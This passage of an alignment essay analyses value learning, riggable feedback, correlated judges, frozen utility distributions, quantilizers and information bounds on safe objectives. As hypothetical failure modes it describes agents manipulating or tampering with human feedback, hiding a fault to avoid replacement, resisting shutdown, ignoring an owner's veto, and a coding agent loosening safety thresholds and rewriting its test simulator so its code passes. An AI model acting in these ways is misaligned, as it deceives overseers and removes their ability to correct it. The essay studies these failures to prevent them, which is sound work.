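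In the experiments, an agent in a small grid can ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. A standard agent gives the two careers equal weight until it hears its first answer, which it then adopts. A second agent defines the right career as the one its mother would name if it went straight to her. The table shows both agents' scores under that definition.

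| What the parents will answer | Type of learning | What the standard agent does | Its true score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Asks its mother, although it knows the answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks its father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
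| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks its father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes steps under both utility functions so that the learning process selects the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to a sure loss of this kind, though this may require relabelling its utility functions.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its utility function rewards a win for its own side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two utility functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each function keeps a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there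 is an uninfluenceable one, over a larger set of environments, that leads to the same optimal behaviour. So even uninfluenceable learning doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the values its designers intended.

The second agent's rule is an example of a general fix. An agent that must maximise whatever function somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the function itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it must instead maximise the function that somebody *would have* written if the agent had never been switched on. The designers then have to define that hypothetical situation precisely, and they lose some freedom to intervene, because a process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. Much of the work therefore has to be finished before deployment, as it does with a fixed φ.

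An ideal assistance game is uninfluenceable, because the human's utility function is fixed before play begins and the agent updates by Bayes' rule. If the agent's model of the human accounts for bribery, a bribed answer gives it no information about values. Laidlaw and colleagues argue on similar grounds that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where an assistant can earn approval by fooling the people who rate it. Their claim is too strong when the human sees only part of the situation. Garber and colleagues cite work by Emmons and others (2024) showing that an assistant may then have an incentive to tamper with what the human observes.

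Human preferences also change, and an assistant that talks to someone every day may change them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns, without measuring the effect, that a system which learns individual preferences could gradually move them towards commercially or politically valuable ones. If this happens, the system's estimate of a user's values may be accurate at every moment even though the system helped to produce those values.

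## What unlimited feedback would and would not settle

To study where a value-learning agent would end up, theorists often assume it has unlimited evidence about human values and ask what could still go wrong. This idealised case is called the *infinite-feedback limit*.

John Wentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, compares reasoning that assumes unlimited data and computing power to planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. The driver of a petrol car can ignore filling stations until late in the planning, because they are everywhere. In an electric car, the charging stations would affect the whole route. Data and computing power are both growing quickly, so Wentworth treats problems that more of them would solve as easy, and problems that would remain even with unlimited amounts of both as hard.

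Prediction counts as easy by this standard, because a learner with no limits could use Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. The hard part is turning what the designers want into a prediction problem. Wentworth notes that data scientists face the same difficulty, since clients rarely come to them with the right data and needing only predictions.

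The method works because any solution to the real problem would also solve the version with unlimited data, so the unlimited version can't be harder. A commenter objected that some failures seem to appear only in the limit. For example, Solomonoff induction might give significant weight to hypotheses containing agents that try to manipulate its predictions. Wentworth replied that the unlimited version allows Solomonoff induction but doesn't require it, and that a problem is easy if people can avoid it by not using a particular algorithm.

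Other failures appear only when data are limited, so solving the problem with unlimited data would still leave them to solve. Shah's list in *What is ambitious value learning?* includes a learned utility function that stops being valid in new situations, and a learner that gets stuck on a poor function because no small change improves it.

The argument also applies only to the problem the theorist has relaxed, so it doesn't rule out a quantilizer that does useful work without having learned human values exactly.

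### A hundred answers

Suppose the trading agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one in which only profit matters and one in which a crash would also be a disaster, and the second is true. The agent asks its owner questions whose answers depend on which function is true. Each of the owner's answers is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and the agent knows this.

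By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds of the function it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If 60 of 100 answers are right and 40 are wrong, the odds of the true function are

1.5^60 / 1.5^40 = 1.5^20 ≈ 3,325 to 1,

so the agent is about 99.97 per cent sure of it. In logarithms, each answer adds 0.2 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.081 to the log-odds on average, and 100 answers add about 8.1. With unlimited answers, the agent becomes certain.

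This is the average path, and chance still affects the result after 100 answers. About 18 per cent of the time, 55 or fewer of the answers are right, which leaves the agent at most 98.3 per cent sure. About one time in 60, most of the answers are wrong and the agent favours the wrong function.

The agent learns much more slowly if most questions have nothing to do with crashes. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, considers a learner for which only a share α of situations is informative. If L is the loss from acting on the wrong function, the expected loss after n questions in the worst case is at least

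(L/4) · exp(−0.081αn)

for answers that are 60 per cent accurate. With α at 1 per cent, 100 questions still leave a bound of 0.23L, and the learner needs about 10,000 to get as much information as the trading agent got from 100. A learner that could recognise the informative situations would need only about 230 answers to bring the expected loss down to 1 per cent of L. It would have to look through about 23,000 situations to find them.

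But Gaikwad's two-action example doesn't fit this formula. The better action differs between the two possible worlds. By Gaikwad's definition of feedback, people tend to choose the better action in one world and the worse action in the other, so they choose each action at the same rate in both worlds. The learner therefore couldn't work out which world it is in, however many answers it received.

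### When both functions predict the same answers

If two utility functions predict the same answers, no answer changes the agent's odds between them. This would happen to the trading agent if it asked only about trades too small to cause a crash. It could solve the problem by asking about larger trades, but some ambiguity remains no matter which questions of a given kind an agent asks.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains when a reward function is inferred from someone's behaviour, under each of the common models of behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent has a single utility function. For example, doubling every utility doesn't change which policy is best. But if the agent averages several functions under φ, doubling one of them doubles its influence on the average.

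Not knowing how much better one option is than another can do real damage. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) studies a learner that receives unlimited, error-free comparisons but no numerical ratings. The following example adapts the paper's example to trading. The agent can't tell in advance which of three kinds of market it will face, so it has to choose one strategy for all of them.

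| | Calm market | Rising market | Falling market | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stocks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed portfolio | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Gold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mixed portfolio is best overall, although it never comes first. If it were worth only 0.1 in each market, its total would be 0.3, but it would still come second every time and all the comparisons would be the same. The agent therefore can't tell from comparisons alone whether the mixed portfolio is the best choice or the worst. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback is equivalent to a voting rule that here gives two points for first place and one for second, so growth stocks win with four points.

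Zhao and colleagues prove that every method that learns only from comparisons has this problem. For any such method and any pretrained model, there is a utility function on which the result falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of available strategies. This is a worst case, and a few numerical ratings are enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

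How often a person makes mistakes can also show how strong her preference is. In a common model, *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the action's reward and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If she picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, the difference in reward is (ln 1.5)/β, which is 0.41 for β = 1 and 0.041 for β = 10. If she always picks A, her choices show only that A is better.

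*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends this to people who are still finding out what they like. If an observer knows only that a person's average loss per decision shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn to choose well by copying her latest choice, but no algorithm can guarantee an accurate estimate of her rewards. If her choices instead approach a Boltzmann distribution with a known β, the observer can recover the rewards from how often she picks each action, provided the sum of the rewards is fixed.

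The size of the reward comes from an assumption about mistakes, which may be false. Zhao and colleagues show that large losses are possible again if the probability of choosing A over B is A's utility divided by the sum of A's and B's utilities. The agent can then learn only the ratio of the two utilities from the answers, so it can't compare what is at stake in different questions.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

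Suppose the owner cares about something neither utility function includes, such as the pensions that depend on the fund. The agent asks the owner about risky trades. "Only profit matters" predicts that the owner will approve 60 per cent of them, and "a crash would also be a disaster" predicts 40 per cent. The owner approves 52 per cent.

After 100 answers, the odds are typically 1.5^4, or about 5 to 1, in favour of "only profit matters", so the agent is about 84 per cent sure of it. After 1,000 answers, the odds are 1.5^40, or about 11 million to one. With more data, the agent converges on the function whose predictions are closest to the actual answers, as measured by KL divergence. That function needn't be the one that leads to the best actions.

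The extra feedback makes the agent more dangerous. If a crash lowers utility by D under the second function, an agent that maximises the average after 100 answers will crash the market only for an extra profit of more than about 0.16D. After 1,000 answers, it will do so for any extra profit above about D/11,000,000.

More feedback also makes the error easier to detect, if somebody checks whether the better hypothesis fits the data. After 100 answers, 52 approvals are unremarkable under a function that predicts 60. After 1,000 answers, 520 approvals are more than five standard deviations below the 600 that function predicts. The designers would then know that something was missing, but they would not know it was pensions.

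An agent can make the same mistake when φ includes the true function but the agent's model of the human is wrong. Suppose a crash would be a disaster, and the owner approves 52 per cent of risky trades because recent profits have made him careless. If the agent assumes that an owner who fears a crash would approve only 40 per cent, it will become certain that he doesn't fear one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inference fails.

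*The Specification Trap* questions whether people have a utility function at all, on the basis of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that some values are incommensurable. To get round this, Shah suggests in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* that one could rank every possible sequence of actions and call any function that makes the best sequence optimal the true one. This requires only that a ranking exists, but incommensurable values may rule that out too. A commenter also pointed out that "best" is a value judgement that nobody knows how to reduce to something measurable.

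Some errors persist because the feedback doesn't improve as more of it arrives. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) sets a total budget ω for imperfect feedback over K learning episodes. With M sources of feedback, the worst-case total loss is at least of the order of the larger of √(K/M) and ω, capped at K and ignoring logarithmic factors. With four sources and ω equal to a tenth of K, the two terms are 50 and 1,000 over 10,000 episodes, and 500 and 100,000 over a million. Per episode, the loss due to limited data falls from 0.005 to 0.0005, while the loss due to imperfect feedback stays at 0.1.

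Optimisation can also make old feedback less relevant, because a policy trained on a reward model starts to produce answers unlike those that people compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives an upper bound on the resulting error, and some terms in the bound remain even with unlimited comparisons. Reweighting the comparisons to match the new policy addresses this mismatch, and the bound for the corrected method is tighter when the largest weight is smaller. Soft optimisation should help limit that weight, since it keeps the policy close to the base distribution.

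### When the answers share errors

The guarantee for independent answers comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, which is much older than AI. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it for an odd number of voters who choose independently between two options and are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half. The probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches one.

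Shared errors put a ceiling on this. Suppose k answers each have variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. That is the variance of the average of n independent answers, where

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If the correlation ρ between answers is 0.1, 100 answers carry about as much information as 9.2 independent ones, and 1,000 as much as 9.9. Even unlimited answers would carry only as much as 1/ρ, or ten, independent ones. On the average path, ten independent answers bring the trading agent to 69 per cent confidence, whereas 100 would bring it to 99.97 per cent.

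For example, suppose the agent puts the same question to many advisers who have all read the same news. On average 60 per cent of them are right, but the share varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which makes the correlation 0.1. If the shares follow a beta distribution, the majority is wrong about a quarter of the time, even with unlimited advisers. When 60 per cent of the advisers favour one function, an agent that allows for the shared news should be only about 67 per cent sure of it, whereas an agent that treats the advisers as independent becomes certain.

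Real correlations can be much higher, at least among language models that judge other models' outputs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Unlimited judges of the same kind would be equivalent to about 2.6. The majority was right 72 per cent of the time, and all nine were wrong on 51 questions. If the judges had erred independently, the expected figures would have been about 94 per cent and fewer than one question.

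More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right at least 91 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the effective number of independent judges was only 1.4. For eleven judges of mixed ability, it was 3.8. Yet the majority of the three strong judges was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for the majority of the eleven. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

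These experiments can't detect every shared error. Kohli counts an answer as correct if it matches the most common choice among 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most of the annotators made would count as correct.

### The easy goal inference problem

So far, the agent has received answers to questions about values. Christiano considers a learner with unlimited computing power and even better evidence, a table showing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* and considers it wide open.

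It is hard because the learner has to decide which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes. Suppose a trader holds on to losing shares for years. She may hate admitting a loss, in which case a good assistant would sell the shares, or she may value loyalty to the companies, in which case it would keep them. The table predicts her behaviour perfectly either way. An agent can imitate her without knowing which explanation is right, but it needs to know in order to do better than she does.

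Making a model's predictions more accurate, which is the usual way to improve it, doesn't help. Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour leads only to imitation, so doing better than imitation depends on the model of human error. Existing error models tend to be simple. Some, for example, treat people as rational apart from random noise. He expects an adequate error model to be at least as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. A simple one can be good enough in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

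Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make part of this argument precise. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. The learner knows her behaviour and has to work backwards to the pair. Several absurd pairs fit the trader perfectly:

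- she wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour whatever the reward;
- she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does in every situation;
- she wants the opposite and always takes the action she likes least.

Every reward function is compatible with the human's behaviour under some planner. Without assumptions about the planner, anything the agent does will have a loss of at least half the largest possible under some compatible reward function.

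Preferring simple explanations isn't enough to rule out the absurd pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Suppose a sensible explanation of the trader takes a million bits. A slightly longer program could run it to obtain her behaviour and then add "she wants exactly this", so the absurd pair is at worst slightly more complex than the sensible one. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes only a short instruction, so simplicity can't clearly separate what she wants from its opposite.

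The proof leaves some room for simplicity to help. "Slightly longer" depends on the programming language, and under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that sensible explanations are much more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds. A sensible explanation would therefore have to include many details that the trader's behaviour doesn't determine.

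Mindermann and Armstrong don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would be sufficient.

In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter suggested first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learning their values only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this assumes people may be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. He thought this assumption was better than most models of human error but could still be wrong, since people might say they want no manipulation and yet be better off if an AI argued with them about their values. The commenter agreed that he was almost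 certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. Shah thought the result might still be close enough for a very good future.

The same commenter also questioned the unlimited data, because someone who has different experiences may become a different person with different values. Her reactions in simulated lives might therefore not be evidence about the original person. Shah suggested starting every simulation from the person as she is now, with her real memories.

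Uncertainty about utility stops helping once an agent has nothing left to learn, so Christiano concludes that designers still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit. He grants that someone who thinks the limit is far away can be more optimistic. As he understands Russell's view, cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that designers always have a model of human values good enough for the AI systems that exist at the time.

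### Which claims depend on the limit

An impossibility proof for unlimited feedback also applies to any smaller amount, because a learner with unlimited feedback could ignore some of it. A guarantee for unlimited feedback doesn't extend to limited feedback without a separate argument about how quickly the learner improves.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) gives such an argument for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of data points, so halving the gap takes four times as much data. The result assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the data cover those features well enough. It also implies that the deployed model will inherit any biases in the data.

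| Claim | Dependence on the limit |
|---|---|
| A learner with sound assumptions becomes certain of the true utility function | Needs the limit |
| An agent stops deferring because it has nothing left to learn | Needs the limit, or an agent that can plan on getting close to it |
| Behaviour and simplicity can't clearly separate values from irrationality | Holds with any amount of data |
| Comparisons alone can miss much better strategies | Holds with any amount of data |
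| A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of γ | Needs no feedback about values |
| A policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n | Holds at finite n, under the stated conditions |
| A learner without the true function becomes confident in a false one | Gets worse towards the limit |
| A learner that ignores shared errors becomes overconfident | Gets worse towards the limit |

The two claims that get worse are about confidence, so their effect depends on how the agent uses that confidence. An agent that optimises harder as its measured error falls is especially vulnerable, as with the mislabelled insurance strategies.

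## Which failures a fixed distribution avoids and which it keeps

If an agent can become more confident in a wrong answer as feedback comes in, one remedy is to stop it from learning. In the comments on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Charlie Steiner worried that Gillen had described an AI that takes "the human's utility function" to be a real thing and "becomes arbitrarily certain that it's found it". Gillen replied that φ stays the same throughout deployment, so the agent can't become more certain. The agent also doesn't treat φ as ordinary uncertainty, because it uses φ only to find a worst-case lower bound on utility. Steiner withdrew the objection. He hadn't read the post properly and had thought that Gillen computed φ from the toy data, when Gillen had generated the data to illustrate φ.

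Steiner had also asked whether an AI could query people without being able to reduce its uncertainty to zero. In response, another commenter guessed that an agent with unlimited feedback would be aligned but not *corrigible* (willing to let people correct it). Commenters then disputed whether there is any moral truth for feedback to reveal. Someone asked why the infinite limit of value learning matters for soft optimisation against a fixed utility distribution. The commenter apologised for not realising that φ was fixed, and nobody answered the question.

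Part of Steiner's worry still applies despite his retraction. Gillen's reliability bound measures how much density φ gives to the true value of each policy, so it depends on there being a true value. Gillen suggests that soft optimisation would suit an operator whose utility function isn't well defined, because φ could stay spread over several functions, but it isn't clear what the bound would measure in that case.

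### Six failures compared

| Failure | φ frozen before deployment | φ updated during deployment |
|---|---|---|
| False certainty | Stays at its level on the day of freezing | Can grow with every answer |
| Manipulated feedback | No gain from rigging the learning, but possible gain from fooling people | Possible gain from both |
| Loss of deference | No deference on questions of value | Deference until little is left to learn |
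| Wrong convergence | Learning stops part of the way there | Learning can go all the way |
| Errors in the original φ | Permanent | Correctable, if feedback reveals them |
| Changing values | The agent pursues the old values | The agent follows the new ones, and may help to change them |

Freezing φ limits false certainty only if designers do it early. In the earlier example where neither utility function mentioned pensions, the trading agent was 84 per cent sure of the wrong function after 100 answers, and after 1,000 its odds on that function were 11 million to one. Freezing φ after 100 answers would have held the agent at 84 per cent. But strong optimisation needs an accurate φ, so designers have a reason to collect all 1,000 answers first. They would then deploy an agent that is falsely certain. They could still check before deployment whether the favoured function fits the data, a chance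 they may not get with an agent that updates itself overnight.

The clearest gain is that an agent with a frozen φ has no reason to ask leading questions to manipulate what it learns, because its utility functions will be the same whatever anyone answers. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, the process is trivially uninfluenceable. The agent may still manipulate people for other reasons. If the designers trained φ on owners' satisfaction ratings and it scores plans by the satisfaction they produce, a plan that deceives the owner can score very well. The agent may also have an incentive to influence what its owners do. Suppose it expects a utility of 0.9 if it keeps running and 0.6 if the owners find a fault and replace it. Hiding the fault is then worth 0.3 to the agent, although it learns nothing by doing so.

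Quantilizing may not help much with this sort of deception, because people do it too. If human traders hide a loss from their employer one time in 50, the 1/q bound limits a 1 per cent quantilizer to 100 times that rate, which is 100/50 = 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't prevent the agent from hiding its losses every time.

### Asking and deferring without learning

It is tempting to conclude that an agent that can't learn values has no reason to ask people anything. That is too strong, because a frozen φ still allows the agent to learn facts. Suppose a trade earns 2 if the market holds up, and φ on average counts a crash as −30. The agent gives a crash a 10 per cent chance, while its owner knows whether one will happen. Trading at once is worth

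0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.2,

and waiting for the owner's decision is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent waits, as in the off-switch game, because the decision tells it something about the market.

If the owner instead vetoes a trade because it would ruin a supplier, and φ gives no weight to suppliers, the veto contains no information the agent can use. The agent therefore has a reason to go ahead anyway if it can. The owner most needs the agent to defer in cases like this one, where φ is wrong.

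Shutdown raises the same difficulty. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it is unlikely to achieve the goal afterwards. Freezing φ doesn't change this. An updating agent does better while it still expects to learn from its owners, but it too can fail when its values are wrong. In a forum post, Skade points out that if an assistance-game agent's goal no longer refers to the human utility function, the agent will not want its operators to correct it. A corrigible agent was meant to keep accepting correction even after such a failure.

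Quantilizing gives an agent no reason to accept shutdown, but it limits how likely the agent is to resist. If resistance has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under γ, a 1 per cent quantilizer resists with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and a 0.1 per cent quantilizer with at most 1 in 100. These bounds are accurate only if the base rate is. Human traders don't get switched off, so the designers would have to estimate the base rate from similar behaviour, such as how often traders carry on after their employer tells them to stop. If one in 200 does, the bound for the 1 per cent quantilizer is one half.

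### Convergence and changing values

The question left unanswered in the comments can be partly answered. Results about what an agent does once it has nothing left to learn don't apply to an agent whose φ was fixed long before that point. But the impossibility results for unlimited feedback also apply to the data used to form a fixed φ, and stopping early doesn't supply the information that this kind of feedback can't provide.

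It is harder to say whether changing values favour a fixed distribution or an updating one. A trading agent with a fixed distribution may keep seeking growth after its owner has retired and wants a safe income. An updating agent could follow that change, but it might also influence what the owner wants, perhaps by showing only reports that make risk look attractive. A fixed φ at least reflects what people wanted before the agent could influence them. But it can't reflect what they hadn't yet thought about, and many people's preferences about the distant future probably aren't detailed enough to act on.

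### How much information a safe fixed objective needs

If errors in a frozen objective are permanent, designers need to know how good the objective has to be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a lower limit on the information the objective must contain if a very capable agent will maximise it.

In this model, the designers' true reward function gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designers choose a proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment completely and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on outcomes, which makes the objective *consequentialist*. The theory does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as "act as a human would". It covers a frozen φ if its utility functions score outcomes and the agent maximises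 their average, because the average is a single fixed reward function.

Marklund and colleagues compare choosing a policy without any information with choosing a reward function without any information and maximising it skilfully. In the first case, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. In the second, a superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images will do everything it can to produce particular images, and the resulting world may look nothing like the present one. They call the best average true reward from the first approach the *contemporary value* and the best from the second the *primordial value*, which they expect to be near zero and much lower than the contemporary value. They set a safety threshold V† between the two values and call performance below it catastrophic.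 "Catastrophic" is therefore a relative term, since the threshold can be as high as what the designers could get by acting in complete ignorance.

For the agent's average true reward to reach V†, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · d(V†, b)

bits of information about the true reward. Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it. The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might turn out to be in, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The remaining factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities V† and b:

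d(v, b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)).

Take a threshold of 0.5, b = 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. Then

d(0.5, 0.01) = 0.5 log₂ 50 + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits,

and dividing by one in a million gives about 2.3 million bits.

The division by p arises because the designers have to plan for contingencies. In a toy version of the proof, each outcome is randomly assigned to one of a million groups, and only the outcomes in one group will turn out to be attainable. The designers don't know which group that will be, so the outcome the proxy ranks highest within each group has to be good for a large share of the groups. If b is 0.01, making that outcome good half the time in one group takes at least 2.33 bits. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the bits needed for each group add up.

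### Is that a prohibitive amount?

In this example, the designers could supply the information needed. The total of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. If they had to supply it through pairwise comparisons, each worth at most one bit, they would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. At one a minute, that is about 39,000 hours, or roughly 19 years of full-time work for one person, so a company could finish in about a year by hiring 19 people. With an attainability of one in a billion, it would take about 19,000 people a year.

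Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could patch this loophole once they knew about it, but there are too many loopholes to list in advance.

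These figures are illustrative, and the first is open to doubt. For small b, the KL factor is roughly V† × log₂(1/b). With V† at 0.5, it reaches a terabyte only if b is about 2^(−16 trillion). People don't care about most of the details in a full record of the grid's future, though such a record might well fill terabytes. If nearly any version of those details is acceptable, acceptable outcomes are far more common than this value of b implies, so the true b is far larger.

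The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that a blackout on Tuesday is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout on Wednesday. Marklund and colleagues relax this by dividing outcomes into known groups, or *cells*. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of a whole cell. They argue that grouping outcomes needn't help, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same environments, and each policy leads to one outcome with certainty, the cell is no more attainable than any single outcome in it.

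That is an extreme case. If a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable in one environment in a million, the agent can reach the cell in about one environment in 1,000, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. A cell such as "the grid runs normally and nobody is hurt" contains an enormous number of detailed histories, and in most environments some of them will be attainable. Human values presumably fall somewhere between these cases, and the theorem doesn't determine where.

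Two other assumptions matter. Whether an outcome is good must be independent of whether the agent can attain it, so good outcomes can't be systematically easier to reach. The designers must also know little about the environment. If they knew it exactly and some outcome was certain to be attainable, p would be 1 and the bound would be 2.33 bits, because they would only have to name one good outcome that the agent could reach.

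The result is still useful for showing that a fixed objective is hard to specify because the designers have to cover situations they can't predict. The bound is only a necessary condition, so a proxy with far more information than the bound requires can still be unsafe.

### The Goldilocks theorem

A proxy with too little information can still be useful if the agent doesn't maximise it. Marklund and colleagues prove this for an agent that starts from P₀, the uniform distribution over the best policies the designers could choose without any information. The agent then picks the distribution P that maximises

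λ · (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P, P₀).

A larger λ means more optimisation pressure. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ raise the average true reward above the contemporary value. This requires only that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value. Marklund and colleagues call this result *Goldilocks' Law*.

When λ is close to zero, increasing it changes the average true reward at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy and true reward under P₀. So if that covariance is positive, optimising the proxy with light enough pressure gives a higher average true reward than P₀.

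The theorem doesn't determine how much pressure designers should apply. Suppose P₀ contains 5,000 dull trading plans with a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.5, and 5,000 good plans with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.6. It also contains some plans that crash the market, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −1.

| λ | Average true reward with 1 crash plan | Average true reward with 100 crash plans |
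|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.535 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.420 |
| 1.5 | 0.577 | 0.191 |
| 3 | 0.481 | −0.816 |
| 5 | −0.702 | −0.996 |

With one crash plan, the best λ in the table, 1.5, gains less than 0.03 over ignoring the proxy, while a λ of 5 loses 1.25. With 100 crash plans, about 1 per cent of the total, any amount of pressure makes things worse. The proxy still ranks most pairs of plans correctly, but the crash plans are so bad and score so highly that its covariance with true reward is negative. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the designers have it. To pick λ, they would have to know how many crash plans there are, or have a measured error like the one in Gillen's scheme.

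The theorem guarantees only some improvement on the contemporary value, and that improvement could be tiny. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that constraining capabilities by the right amount leads to "valuable outcomes".

### Would continual updating do better?

Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy continually to reduce risk without giving up capability. The designers could comment on the behaviour they observe, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn what people want from the environment. They expect this to do better than fixing the proxy at the start, but they don't prove it, and they leave the conditions under which it would avert catastrophe to future work.

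The toy problem supports this idea. If the agent first finds out which of the million groups is attainable and then asks only about that group, by the same argument it needs only 2.33 bits instead of 2.3 million. Most of the information a frozen objective must contain is for situations that never arise, and an agent that can ask later doesn't need it.

But those bits help only if the agent has not manipulated them and they arrive in time. An agent that already knows its environment is also best placed to know whom to ask, and what to ask them, to get a convenient answer. The agent in the toy problem cannot influence the feedback, so the example shows the savings from updating and none of the risks. Comments on observed behaviour also come too late if the first serious mistake is catastrophic. Updating is attractive for errors that are visible and reversible. For other errors, the case for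 freezing φ and limiting optimisation is stronger, although the designers then have to accept a weaker agent.

Fixing an objective is also different from fixing a system's parameters. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often train an AI system by reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy it with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything during deployment, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues also leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

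### Retraining between deployments

One compromise is to keep φ fixed while the agent runs and replace φ afterwards. The designers switch the agent off after a fixed period, collect new labels, measure the error again and deploy a successor with a new φ and a new q. Gillen has something similar in mind for the long run. He expects to need the first softly optimising system to help find a more permanent solution to alignment, which people would then use to build a more powerful system.

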